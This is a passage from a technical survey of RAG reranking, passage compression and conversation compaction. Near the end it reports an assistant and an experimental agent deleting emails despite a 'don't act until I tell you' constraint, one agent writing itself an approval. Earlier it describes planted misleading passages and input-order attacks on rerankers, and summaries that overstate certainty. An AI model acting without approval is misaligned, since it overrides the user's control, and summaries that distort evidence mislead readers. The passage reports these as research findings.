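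With five passages, the cross-encoder made no real difference (0.286). However, on every dataset the average input length was the same for every reranker, to a tenth of a token. This strongly suggests that BM25 had supplied only five passages, so the rerankers could reorder them but not replace any. The test therefore shows little about what happens when a reranker cuts 50 candidates to five.

Rerankers also handle negation better than a first search does, which matters for a rule that begins "Contractors are not entitled". The NevIR test uses pairs of passages that differ by a negation, with one question for each passage. A system passes a pair only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions, and random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. In *Preference Is Not Position* (2026), a combined search scored 21.2%. Reranking its top 20 results raised the score to 43.4% with a BGE reranker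 and 59.0% with a Qwen one.

A reranker can also make results worse if its training doesn't suit the documents. *SciRet* (2026) reports a test on scientific text with a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions with labelled passages. Without reranking, 60.0% of the top five results were relevant. Reranking lowered that share to 40.4% at one test scale and 36.8% at a larger one.

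Questions that require inference are also hard for rerankers. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tested five rerankers on passages that support an answer without stating it, and found only marginal gains. Further training on such questions made the best reranker worse. The contractor's question is a mild case, because answering it requires working out that "leave under section 4" means parental leave.

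### Relevance and usefulness

The handbook chunks on applications and pensions are relevant to parental leave but don't help to answer the question. A person reading search results can skip them, but in a pipeline that passes only three chunks to the generator, they take up two of the three places. Some researchers therefore want to rank passages by how useful they are to the generator, and have tried different ways to measure this.

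Song and colleagues use the generator's confidence. Their method, Information Gain Pruning (IGP), has the generator draft an answer to the question without any passage, then again with each candidate passage on its own. At each step *t* of a draft, IGP takes the *K* most likely next tokens, rescales their probabilities *p* to add up to 1, and calculates how evenly they are spread:

$$u_t=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{v=1}^{K}p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}.$$

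The result is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all *K* are equally likely. The average over the *T* steps of the draft is its normalised uncertainty, *NU*, and the information gain of a passage *d* is the amount by which it lowers this uncertainty:

$$NU(q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t,\qquad IG(d,q)=NU(q)-NU(q\mid d).$$

IGP ranks the passages by information gain, removes those below a threshold, and applies the usual cut-off to the rest. The experiments used *K* = 128 and limited drafts to 32 tokens. The method needs no training or reference answers, but it runs the generator an extra *N* + 1 times per question for *N* candidates. The token counts below cover only the final answer.

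| Method | F1, one passage | Tokens | F1, up to five passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 | 217 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.274 | 216 | 0.286 | 837 |
| Information gain, ranking only | 0.249 | 216 | 0.288 | 837 |
| IGP, threshold 0 | 0.282 | 191 | 0.310 | 511 |
| IGP, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 | 115 | 0.322 | 203 |

When information gain was used only to rank passages, it did worse than the cross-encoder. The improvement came from the threshold, as Song and colleagues point out. But they did not test the cross-encoder with its own threshold, so removing weak passages by any reasonable measure may produce part of the same improvement.

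Another possible explanation is that the generator often answered from its training because IGP gave it no passage. Going from one passage to five adds about 155 tokens per passage, so the rest of the prompt takes about 62. With a threshold of 0.05 and room for one passage, the average prompt had 115 tokens, enough for only about a third of a passage, so IGP probably passed on nothing for roughly two questions in three. Answering from training would not help with questions about a private handbook.

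A confident generator can also be wrong. The general rule alone could make a generator very sure of "sixteen weeks", and IGP would then rate that rule highly. Song and colleagues list "conditional constraints" among the contents that can make a generator less certain, but the contractor's answer depends on a condition.

They also argue that relevance scores are a poor guide to answer quality. On 2,724 questions, IGP with the higher threshold had the lowest nDCG of all the methods but the highest F1. The evidence for a general mismatch is weaker than this result suggests. Among the five other methods, relevance and answer quality were closely related when one passage was used, with the cross-encoder best on both and BM25 worst on both. With five passages, their F1 scores differed by less than 0.004. No method's nDCG was above about 0.10, so the relevance labels may have missed many passages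 that contained an answer.

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, measure usefulness by whether the answer is right. For each training question, a language model answers with one passage at a time, and the usefulness *U* of a passage is the score of that answer:

$$U(q,d)=\mathcal{P}\big(y_q,\hat{y}_q(d)\big),$$

where *y* is the reference answer, *ŷ* is the model's answer with passage *d*, and 𝒫 is a measure such as F1. A small reranker then learns to predict the resulting order from 14 features of the question and passage, such as their lengths, the rarity of their words and the BM25 score. It is a LambdaMART model, a sum of many small decision trees. For each pair in which passage *i* is more useful than passage *j*, training adjusts their scores *s* according to

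$$\lambda_{ij}=-\sigma\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma(s_i-s_j)}}\cdot\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}.$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the reranker puts the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it puts them in the right order by a wide margin. The last term is the change in nDCG if the two passages swapped places, so mistakes near the top of the list count for more. The constant σ sets the scale.

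The pipeline retrieved ten passages and kept five. With BM25 and the generator Qwen2.5-14B, using LURE-RAG instead of the retriever's own order raised accuracy from 35.5% to 37.1% on Natural Questions and from 39.8% to 40.6% on the quiz dataset TriviaQA. A variant that trained a small neural network in place of the trees reached 38.2% and 41.9%. With a generator of one billion parameters, LURE-RAG gained only 0.15 percentage points on Natural Questions. Chandra and colleagues did not test a cross-encoder trained on relevance, which might have gained as much.

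LURE-RAG needs reference answers for training, but once trained it requires no extra runs of the generator for a live question. Its measure of usefulness is also sounder than confidence, because a passage that leads to a confident wrong answer scores poorly. However, both methods assess each passage alone. If the handbook's exception said only "This does not apply to contractors", that chunk would be useful only alongside the general rule, so neither method could detect its value.

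### How many passages the generator can use

Passing more chunks to the generator may reduce the risk of losing an exception. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested this on 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. It used chunks of 80 to 140 tokens and a small older model, FLAN-T5-base, as the generator. The table gives averages over all chunk sizes.

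| Chunks retrieved | Right source retrieved | Answer present in the context | F1 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

Each increase in retrieval brought in more evidence, but the answers were best with three chunks. The second and third columns differ because a program had to fit the chunks into a budget of about 452 tokens, a step called packing. Muthyam records three kinds of failure separately: retrieval failures, in which no chunk comes from the right source; packing failures, in which the answer is missing from the final context; and generation failures, in which the generator has the answer but doesn't give it. His packing failure rate also includes most questions for which retrieval had already failed, so the difference between the two columns,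 about three to four percentage points, better measures what packing itself lost.

Evidence can also disappear before the search begins. Muthyam's program split the text into chunks and discarded leftover chunks of about 20 tokens or fewer. At the smallest chunk size, the splitting and discarding together made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable.

Muthyam suggests that F1 fell because the extra text distracted the generator or because some prompts were too long. Prompt length is a plausible cause because the software cut off inputs at 512 tokens and the question came after the chunks, so the longest prompts may have lost part of the question. With 120-token chunks, F1 fell from 0.556 to 0.242 when the number of chunks rose from three to five, even though the answer was present more often. A drop that steep looks more like a technical fault than distraction.

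Chen, Hou and Rui provide better evidence of distraction. They used NoLiMa, a test that hides a relevant sentence in a long stretch of book text and words the question so that it doesn't repeat the sentence's terms. Gemma 3 12B, a newer generator, answered 22.2% of the questions correctly when it received the full 32,000 tokens, including the relevant sentence, and 95.1% when it received only that sentence. This is a strong argument for reranking with a tight cut-off, provided that the relevant sentence is kept.

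A passage's position in the context may matter too. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models answered best when the relevant document came first or last in a long prompt and worst when it was in the middle, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 among the models they tested, both long since replaced.

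Newer models don't all follow this pattern. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a preference for early passages in questions that involve images, and cites earlier work in which the direction of the bias varied between model families. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the dip in the middle was clearest in shorter prompts, while in longer ones accuracy fell when the relevant page came earlier. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper named after the effect, attributes it to training. Some training tasks require information from far back in the text and others require recent information, so a model trained on both learns to favour the two ends.

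In ordinary RAG, the effect of passage order may be small. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that position matters only marginally in practical settings, where distracting passages can also occupy the favoured positions. Song and colleagues likewise found that average F1 changed by no more than 0.005 when five rerankers ordered the same five passages differently. With so few passages, a reranker affects the answer mainly through which passages it removes.

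### Rerankers in sequence

Because cross-encoders are slow, some pipelines first shorten the list with a faster reranker. Chen, Hou and Rui measured how such a cascade affects the evidence. Their fast reranker, Cache-Pointwise, uses stored sentence embeddings. It passed half of the sentences to the next reranker, which selected up to 30% of the original text. The table shows results from 870 NoLiMa tests with Gemma 3 12B as the generator.

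| Reranking | Evidence kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder alone | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Cache-Pointwise alone | 86.1% | 31.5% |
| Cache-Pointwise, then cross-encoder | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| Cache-Pointwise, then Provence | 77.1% | 31.7% |

In the cascades, the evidence remained in 97.1% of tests after the fast reranker. The cross-encoder then removed a quarter of the evidence that reached it. Adding the fast reranker made the cross-encoder more accurate and 1.58 times as fast, but dropping the cross-encoder would have been better still. A developer who compared the cascade only with the old cross-encoder setup would see a clear improvement and have no reason to suspect that the cross-encoder was a problem.

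Part of the rise from 50.7% to 72.5% is arithmetic. A budget of 30% of the original text is almost 60% of the text left after halving, so even a random choice from that half would be more likely to include the evidence. The rise may therefore overstate how badly cross-encoders do with many candidates.

An average can also hide losses. Provence, unlike the cross-encoder, scores each sentence together with the surrounding text. On questions that need world knowledge, Provence alone lost the evidence in 362 tests, and adding Cache-Pointwise recovered it in 237 of them. But the combination also lost the evidence in 59 of the 268 tests in which Provence alone kept it. Chen and colleagues report both rates, which they call repair and breakage.

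The best arrangement also depended on the generator. Llama 3.1 8B gave 21.8% correct answers with Cache-Pointwise followed by Provence and 26.6% with Cache-Pointwise alone, even though it received the same selected text as Gemma.

These losses are probably larger than most pipelines would see, because the cross-encoder was a small model trained on web passages and NoLiMa is designed to avoid shared wording between questions and evidence. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, when there was room for half the sentences, the same cross-encoder kept 88.2% of the evidence on its own, and Cache-Pointwise made no significant difference to the answers.

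### Input order and misleading passages

A listwise reranker should rank chunks the same way whatever order they arrive in, but many don't. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) traces this to the design of most language models, which process each token using only the tokens before it and also encode its position. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), rankings got worse when the relevant passages were not at the start of the list. Pipelines often supply chunks in the retriever's order, so a chunk the retriever ranked too low may also start at a disadvantage with the reranker.

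One remedy is to rank the chunks in several orders and combine the results, though this takes extra runs. Another is to train the reranker on lists in which each passage appears equally often in every position, which made rankings depend less on the input order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), which tested recommendation systems, found that effective rerankers aren't always consistent across input orders. A reranker can therefore score well on average and still reverse its preference between two items when their order in the prompt changes.

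Someone who controls the input order could exploit this. In a test on film recommendations, *Ranked by Position* (2026) tried 50 orders of the same candidates, without changing their text, and pushed 12% of the targeted items into the top five. With a reranker designed to ignore input order, the figure was 0%. An attacker would need access to the step between retrieval and reranking, which outsiders rarely have.

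Planting text requires less access, because anyone who can add documents to the collection can try to write a passage that ranks highly for certain questions. In *DeepEra*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) had a language model write passages that resembled the evidence for scientific questions but did not support the answer, then added these to the candidates. The precision of the final answers fell significantly with most of the rerankers they tested. They did not study attackers, but the result gives some idea of how planted text could affect answers.

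The paper's own reranker, DeepEra, was more resistant to the misleading passages. It uses a language model to identify what kind of answer the question needs, score each passage from 0 to 1 on whether it contains direct evidence, and drop those below 0.8. With the misleading passages present, DeepEra ranked the right passage first for 66.6% of the questions, more than five percentage points above the best competitor. It did about as well as the best competitor when the right passage only had to be in the top three.

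A language model wrote all the misleading passages, so the test can't separate a tendency to favour irrelevant text from a possible preference for machine-written text. DeepEra also condenses each remaining passage to one or two sentences before the generator receives it, which may account for some of the improvement in the generator's answers.

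## Summarising retrieved passages

DeepEra acts as a compressor when it condenses each remaining passage to one or two sentences. Besides keeping or dropping whole passages, as a reranker with a cut-off does, a compressor changes the text inside them, so the generator can receive a passage's main point without its conditions.

Shorter passages take less compute to process and use less of the generator's limited context. Shortening can also improve answers by removing distractions, as in the NoLiMa test. Agents need compression most. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RECON* that a search agent normally adds the raw results of every search to its context, so the context keeps growing.

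### Selecting, deleting and rewriting

The most cautious method selects whole sentences without rewording them. Provence, one of the rerankers in the NoLiMa test, works this way. Anyone can check the result by looking for each sentence in the original. But a selected sentence may depend on a neighbour that was left out, such as an exception that depends on the rule before it.

Other compressors delete individual tokens. LLMLingua, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023 as the first of a family of such tools, drops tokens that carry little information. The usual measure of a token's information is its surprisal,

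$$s(x_t)=-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to the token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 carries 10 bits. Deletion by this score removes predictable words such as "of" and keeps names and numbers. However, a predictable word can still be essential. After "Contractors are", a model might well expect "not", and deleting it would reverse the handbook's exception.

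The third method has a language model write a new, shorter text. RECOMP, which Fangyuan Xu, Weijia Shi and Eunsol Choi published in 2024, trained a summariser for pipelines that search once and then answer. A rewritten summary can combine facts from several passages and still read well. It is also the hardest to check, because none of its sentences need occur in the source. (Some compressors go further and replace the text with vectors that only the model can use, which leaves a person nothing to read at all.)

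### A summariser inside a search agent

The agent Search-R1 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching, with a reward for a final answer that exactly matches the reference answer. It normally reads the retrieved passages in full. RECON adds a summariser, a separate model with three billion parameters, which condenses the results of each search into one short text for Search-R1 to read.

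Xu and colleagues trained the summariser in two stages. It first learned to pick out the relevant passage from ten candidates for a web question. It then learned to imitate about 1.47 million summaries by GPT-4o-mini, each written to prioritise one of six qualities, such as completeness, factual correctness or clarity. The experiments used the clarity setting, which gave the shortest summaries, averaging 581 characters compared with 714 for completeness. The summariser stayed fixed while the agent trained.

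| Average over seven question sets | Search-R1 | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, agent with 3 billion parameters | 0.303 | 0.347 |
| Exact match, agent with 7 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.444 |
| Context length, larger agent | 948 | 620 |
| Seconds per question, larger agent | 28.8 | 19.9 |
| Searches per question, larger agent | 2.13 | 1.84 |

Training the smaller agent also took 13.9 hours instead of 14.7, even with the extra summarising.

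The gain in accuracy could also be due to RECON's larger search allowance. RECON retrieved five passages per search and could search up to five times, while Search-R1 had a limit of three for both. Xu and colleagues argue that the allowance can't explain the gain, because RECON did badly when they kept it but skipped the summariser's first training stage. The smaller agent then scored 0.295, below Search-R1, and the larger agent's training collapsed. This shows that a poor summariser does harm. They don't report a run of Search-R1 with five uncompressed passages per search and up to five searches, which they would need to show that a good summariser helps. The evidence that RECON shortens the context is more convincing, since the context was 35% shorter despite the extra passages.

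One of the authors also read 100 summaries and judged that 14 had lost information needed for the answer. The true rate of loss may be lower, because most of the printed examples point to a failure in retrieval. For the question "What does HP mean in war and order?", which is about a game, the retrieved documents were about the company Hewlett-Packard, and the summariser correctly wrote that they did not define the term. The audit could also have missed some losses, because its questions ask for a name, a date or a number, and a summary that kept the date but dropped an exception would have passed.

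### What the generator cannot recover

Let *F* be a fact that the documents settle, such as whether contractors get parental leave. Let *D* be the retrieved passages, *P* the summary and *A* the generator's answer. If the summary is the generator's only source of information about *F*, the four form a chain,

$$F\rightarrow D\rightarrow P\rightarrow A,$$

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

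$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has 1 bit. For any such chain, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(F;A)\le I(F;P)\le I(F;D).$$

Processing a text can preserve or lose information about *F* but can't create any. If a summary would read the same whether or not contractors get leave, a larger generator or a better prompt can't recover the answer from the summary.

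The loss can be bigger than it looks. Suppose four out of eight companies' handbooks contain an exception for contractors, and a summariser keeps it in three of those four. The full passages settle the question every time, so they carry 1 bit. Of the eight summaries, three mention the exception and five don't, and one of those five comes from a handbook that has it. A one-in-five chance has an uncertainty of 0.722 bits, so

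$$I(F;P)=1-\tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.722\approx 0.55\text{ bits}.$$

Dropping one exception in four costs almost half the information, because a summary without an exception no longer proves that there is none.

The generator may still answer correctly if it has another source of information about *F*, such as its training. If θ is what the generator learned in training, the limit on the answer becomes *I*(*F*; *P*, θ), which can be much larger than *I*(*F*; *P*) for a well-known fact. This is how Lewis and colleagues' system could answer some questions without a document that contained the answer. A test on public facts can therefore miss faults in a compressor that a test on a private handbook would expose.

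Xu and colleagues write that their agent often recovered from a poor summary by searching again. It had learned to rephrase the query when nothing in the results supported an answer. A summary whose only fault is a missing exception would not prompt it to rephrase.

The inequality limits the information available to the generator, but a real generator uses only part of that information, so compression doesn't necessarily make answers worse. In the NoLiMa test, Gemma answered far better from the single sentence than from the full text, which included everything in that sentence.

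### How a summary changes the meaning

The table shows six distortions. The first and last examples are hypothetical. The X-ray report comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, and the drug trial from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The two examples about AI models come from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

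| Distortion | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | Staff get sixteen weeks of leave; contractors get none | Staff get sixteen weeks of leave |
| Lost uncertainty | A lung disease, among other causes, may explain a feature of the X-ray | The lung disease explains it |
| Claim too general | At two doses, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes |
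| Sources merged | Three techniques each reduce a model's running costs in certain settings; no source tests them together | Using all three keeps very large models fast |
| Conflict smoothed over | The image generator Emu3 beats its rival SDXL in human ratings but scores lower on the GenEval test | Emu3's design appears more promising |
| Lost attribution | According to the staff association, contractors can claim leave | Contractors can claim leave |

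In every row, the source supports at least part of the new claim. A program that looks for one supporting passage per claim could therefore pass most of these claims.

Omission and distortion need separate measures. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical text, first checks whether a summary keeps a diagnosis. Among the diagnoses kept, its "uncertainty retained rate" is the share expressed with the same degree of doubt as in the source, and its "certainty assertion rate" is the share that have become definite. A summariser that left out every doubtful diagnosis could do well on both rates, and only the first check would detect the omissions.

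### How often it happens

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 medical articles from ten language models. They checked whether the summaries turned results about the people studied into claims about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations. Summaries of the abstracts had twice the odds of containing such a general conclusion as the abstracts themselves. Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek contained one 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

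Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a general conclusion. A short summary therefore doesn't have to overgeneralise, although these experts may be more careful than most science writers.

The figures probably overstate the practical harm. A change of tense alone counts as overgeneralising, so the totals include rewordings as mild as "was associated" to "is associated". The study can't separate these rewordings from cases like the dulaglutide summary, which omits the doses and trial length that a doctor would want to know.

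Belem and colleagues tested newer models on a simpler task. Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, or rewrote them for newspaper readers or patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the certainty of each original and its rewrite without knowing which was which. Certainty changed in 30% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the model, and in about 75% when two of the models rewrote findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The models didn't have to shorten anything, so pressure to be brief can't be the whole explanation.

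Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. One Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences in its first paraphrase and 40% by the fifth. This is a concern for RAG because a compressor may rewrite a passage before the generator rewrites it again. However, judgments of certainty are subjective, and the study's human annotators agreed only weakly with one another, although GPT-5.4-mini matched their average better than a typical annotator did.

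Counting hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" would be more objective but can mislead. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) measured hedges in transcripts of Japanese videos. When a RAG method shortened the transcripts, the overall rate of hedges fell significantly. Conversational hedges became less frequent, while the rate of formal ones did not change significantly. Some of the hedges removed may have been ordinary hesitation in speech.

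The most recent evidence concerns agents that search the web and write long reports. Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. One program then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A language model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They count a score of 3 or more as materially "smoothed", meaning the conclusion is more decisive than the evidence allows. The table gives the results for one of their four sets of questions.

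| System | Materially smoothed (3 to 5) | Severely smoothed (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These rates depend on a strict judge. When a person scored 73 of the claims by the same rules, 93% of the scores were within one point of the judge's, but the person confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge had marked 3 or higher. The order of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages, but the problem clearly persists in newer models.

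Part of the cause arises before the model starts writing. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, short extracts selected by the search tool, with a median length of 585 characters. It opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A limitation in the body of a paper may therefore never reach the model that cites it.

Readers are unlikely to notice such losses, because the summaries read well. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so heavier compression does not explain the information the models lost.

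Position in the source has a smaller effect. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. This difference disfavours exceptions, which usually come after the rule.

### Web pages that a smaller model reads first

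Some assistants put a summariser between a web page and the main model. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent developer's account of Anthropic's coding assistant, describes a tool called WebFetch. As of October 2025, it converted a page to plain formatted text, cut the text off at 100 KB and passed it, with the main model's question, to a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The small model had to reply concisely, using only the page, with no quotation longer than 125 characters.

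The handbook's exception would fit within that 125-character limit, but the conclusion of the dulaglutide trial is about 250 characters long. A quotation cut off at the limit would end after "26 weeks" and before any mention of the patients, so the small model would have to split the sentence or paraphrase it. The main model could not check the paraphrase because it never sees the page. The reply would also depend on the main model's question. If the question was how many weeks of leave staff get, a concise reply could leave out contractors without being wrong.

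Anthropic's interface for developers instead retrieves the full text of a page for the main model to analyse, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. Newer versions can also filter the text first. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, describes how Claude writes and runs code that removes the irrelevant parts of search results before the results enter its context. The same model that answers the question therefore decides what to keep, but before it has read the full results.

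### Does shortening improve answers?

The inequality still allows performance to improve, and several results suggest that it does. Anthropic reports that dynamic filtering raised the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by an average of 11% on two web research tests, while using 24% fewer input tokens. These are the vendor's own figures, and the method filters text instead of summarising it. Search-R1 also did better with RECON, but the larger search allowance may explain some or all of that gain.

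Singha Roy and colleagues compare full documents with extracts more directly. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports without searching again, giving one version of each model the full text of the cited documents and another only the extracts that the scoring program had collected. They then scored the revised reports against expert checklists.

| Material for the revision | Luna: gain in score | Tokens | Sonnet 5: gain in score | Tokens |
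|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | – | +1.1 | – |
| Full cited documents | +4.1 | 117,000 | +9.7 | 324,000 |
| Extracts | +4.4 | 11,000 | +12.0 | 65,000 |

The extracts did at least as well as the full documents with a fifth to a tenth of the text. But they were unusually good extracts, because programs had searched every cited document for evidence for and against each claim, which most compressors don't do. The checklists also measured a report's general quality, not whether its claims were too strong.

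The evidence supports removing irrelevant text, provided that the selection is good, but is much weaker for rewriting what remains. Most of the accuracy tests use questions with short answers, so a summary can score well by keeping a name or number and rarely loses marks for omitting a condition. The benefit may also shrink as generators improve. RECON's relative gain was 14.5% for the smaller agent and 3.0% for the larger one, possibly because larger models cope better with distracting text. Xu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the summariser was too small for the larger agent.

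### Keeping the conditions

A summariser given the user's question can keep the details relevant to it. RECON's instructions for GPT-4o-mini sensibly included both the question and the search query. If the rewriter had dropped "contractor" and the summariser saw only the rewritten query, nothing in that query would indicate that the contractor exception was worth keeping, even if the retriever had found it.

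Instructions can help or backfire, depending on their wording. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a general conclusion nearly doubled. Belem and colleagues found that changes to the prompt could reduce but not eliminate distortions of certainty. Sampling settings are no more dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee saw fewer general conclusions at a temperature of 0, where a model picks its most likely next word, but Belem and colleagues found that the equivalent setting increased distortion. The tasks and models differed, so developers should test the setting on their own documents.

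Access to the original text makes careful instructions more effective. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again from the full text of the documents the models had cited, with and without instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The table shows the share of materially smoothed claims.

| Input | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
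| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The two changes together did more than either did alone. A model can't include a limitation it has never seen, and it may leave out one it has seen unless asked for it. But the reports were up to 1.6 times as long, and the full documents took far more tokens than snippets.

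Another arrangement uses fewer resources: it passes on exact extracts with pointers to their place in the source, and the generator can open the original when an extract looks incomplete. Some agents already have the tools for this. The tool description *agentic fetch*, on git.secluded.site, covers a tool that uses a small model to read a web page, and it directs agents that need the raw content to a separate tool, which is also faster and cheaper. But the agent has to detect that it needs the raw content, and a fluent summary gives it little reason to check.

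A separate check can compare every summary with its source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a checklist for this purpose, with questions on whether a summary drops hedges such as "may", presents a tentative claim as definite, or misattributes a claim. For the handbook, a developer could add a question about exceptions. The checker would still have to process the full passages, but the generator would not.

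## Summarising the conversation so far

When a compressor leaves a condition out of a handbook passage, the full passage is still in the index, and another search can find it. Compaction shortens the conversation, and the pipeline can't search for what was removed. Suppose the contractor mentions their status in the first message and a later summary leaves it out. The rewriter also works from the shortened history, so it can't add "contractor" to the next search, and the chatbot answers "sixteen weeks". An instruction such as "don't email HR until I've seen the draft" can be lost in the same way.

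Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software, do research or handle email, because their histories grow fastest. A single run of some coding tests produces several hundred thousand tokens (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*), more than many models can read at once.

### What triggers compaction and what replaces the history

An agent compacts when its context nears a limit, usually 90% to 95% of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code starts when its token estimate comes within 13,000 tokens of the effective limit, and Hermes starts at about half of the window. Some developers compact far earlier, because models reason less well over long inputs. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026)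 reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

At that point the program sends the history to a language model, usually the one already doing the task, with an instruction to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default prompt from Anthropic's documentation. The prompt explains that the summary may replace the history and continues: "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt from Pi, an open-source coding agent, does have a heading for constraints and preferences, as well as headings for goals, progress and next steps.

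The summary then replaces the history, though some programs also keep some of the original messages. Hermes leaves the first three and a stretch of recent ones unchanged, and Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back. Many agents also store the whole transcript, but the model normally continues from the summary alone. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the cost and time of making a fresh summary for every query. With Claude Fable 5, each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

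### An agent that deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the assistant OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. Wang and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether compaction could cause this.

In one experiment, researchers filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it with Pi's prompt, then continued from the summary after a scripted message such as "Keep going." No message approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five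 times, with a differently worded message each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, constraint restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unapproved deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Of the 100 sessions, 75 started from a summary that had dropped the constraint, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) that started from a summary containing the constraint.

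These rates are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because five sessions share each summary and everything before it. The zero comes from 20 separate runs. The agent was also further into the task after compaction, when deleting emails might seem the natural next step, and no comparison run reached that point with its history intact. Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Progress through the task doesn't explain this drop, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes.

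The remaining 13 show that an agent can also ignore a constraint it can see. One agent wrote itself something resembling an approval and deleted an email. Another asked the user for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many constraints survive

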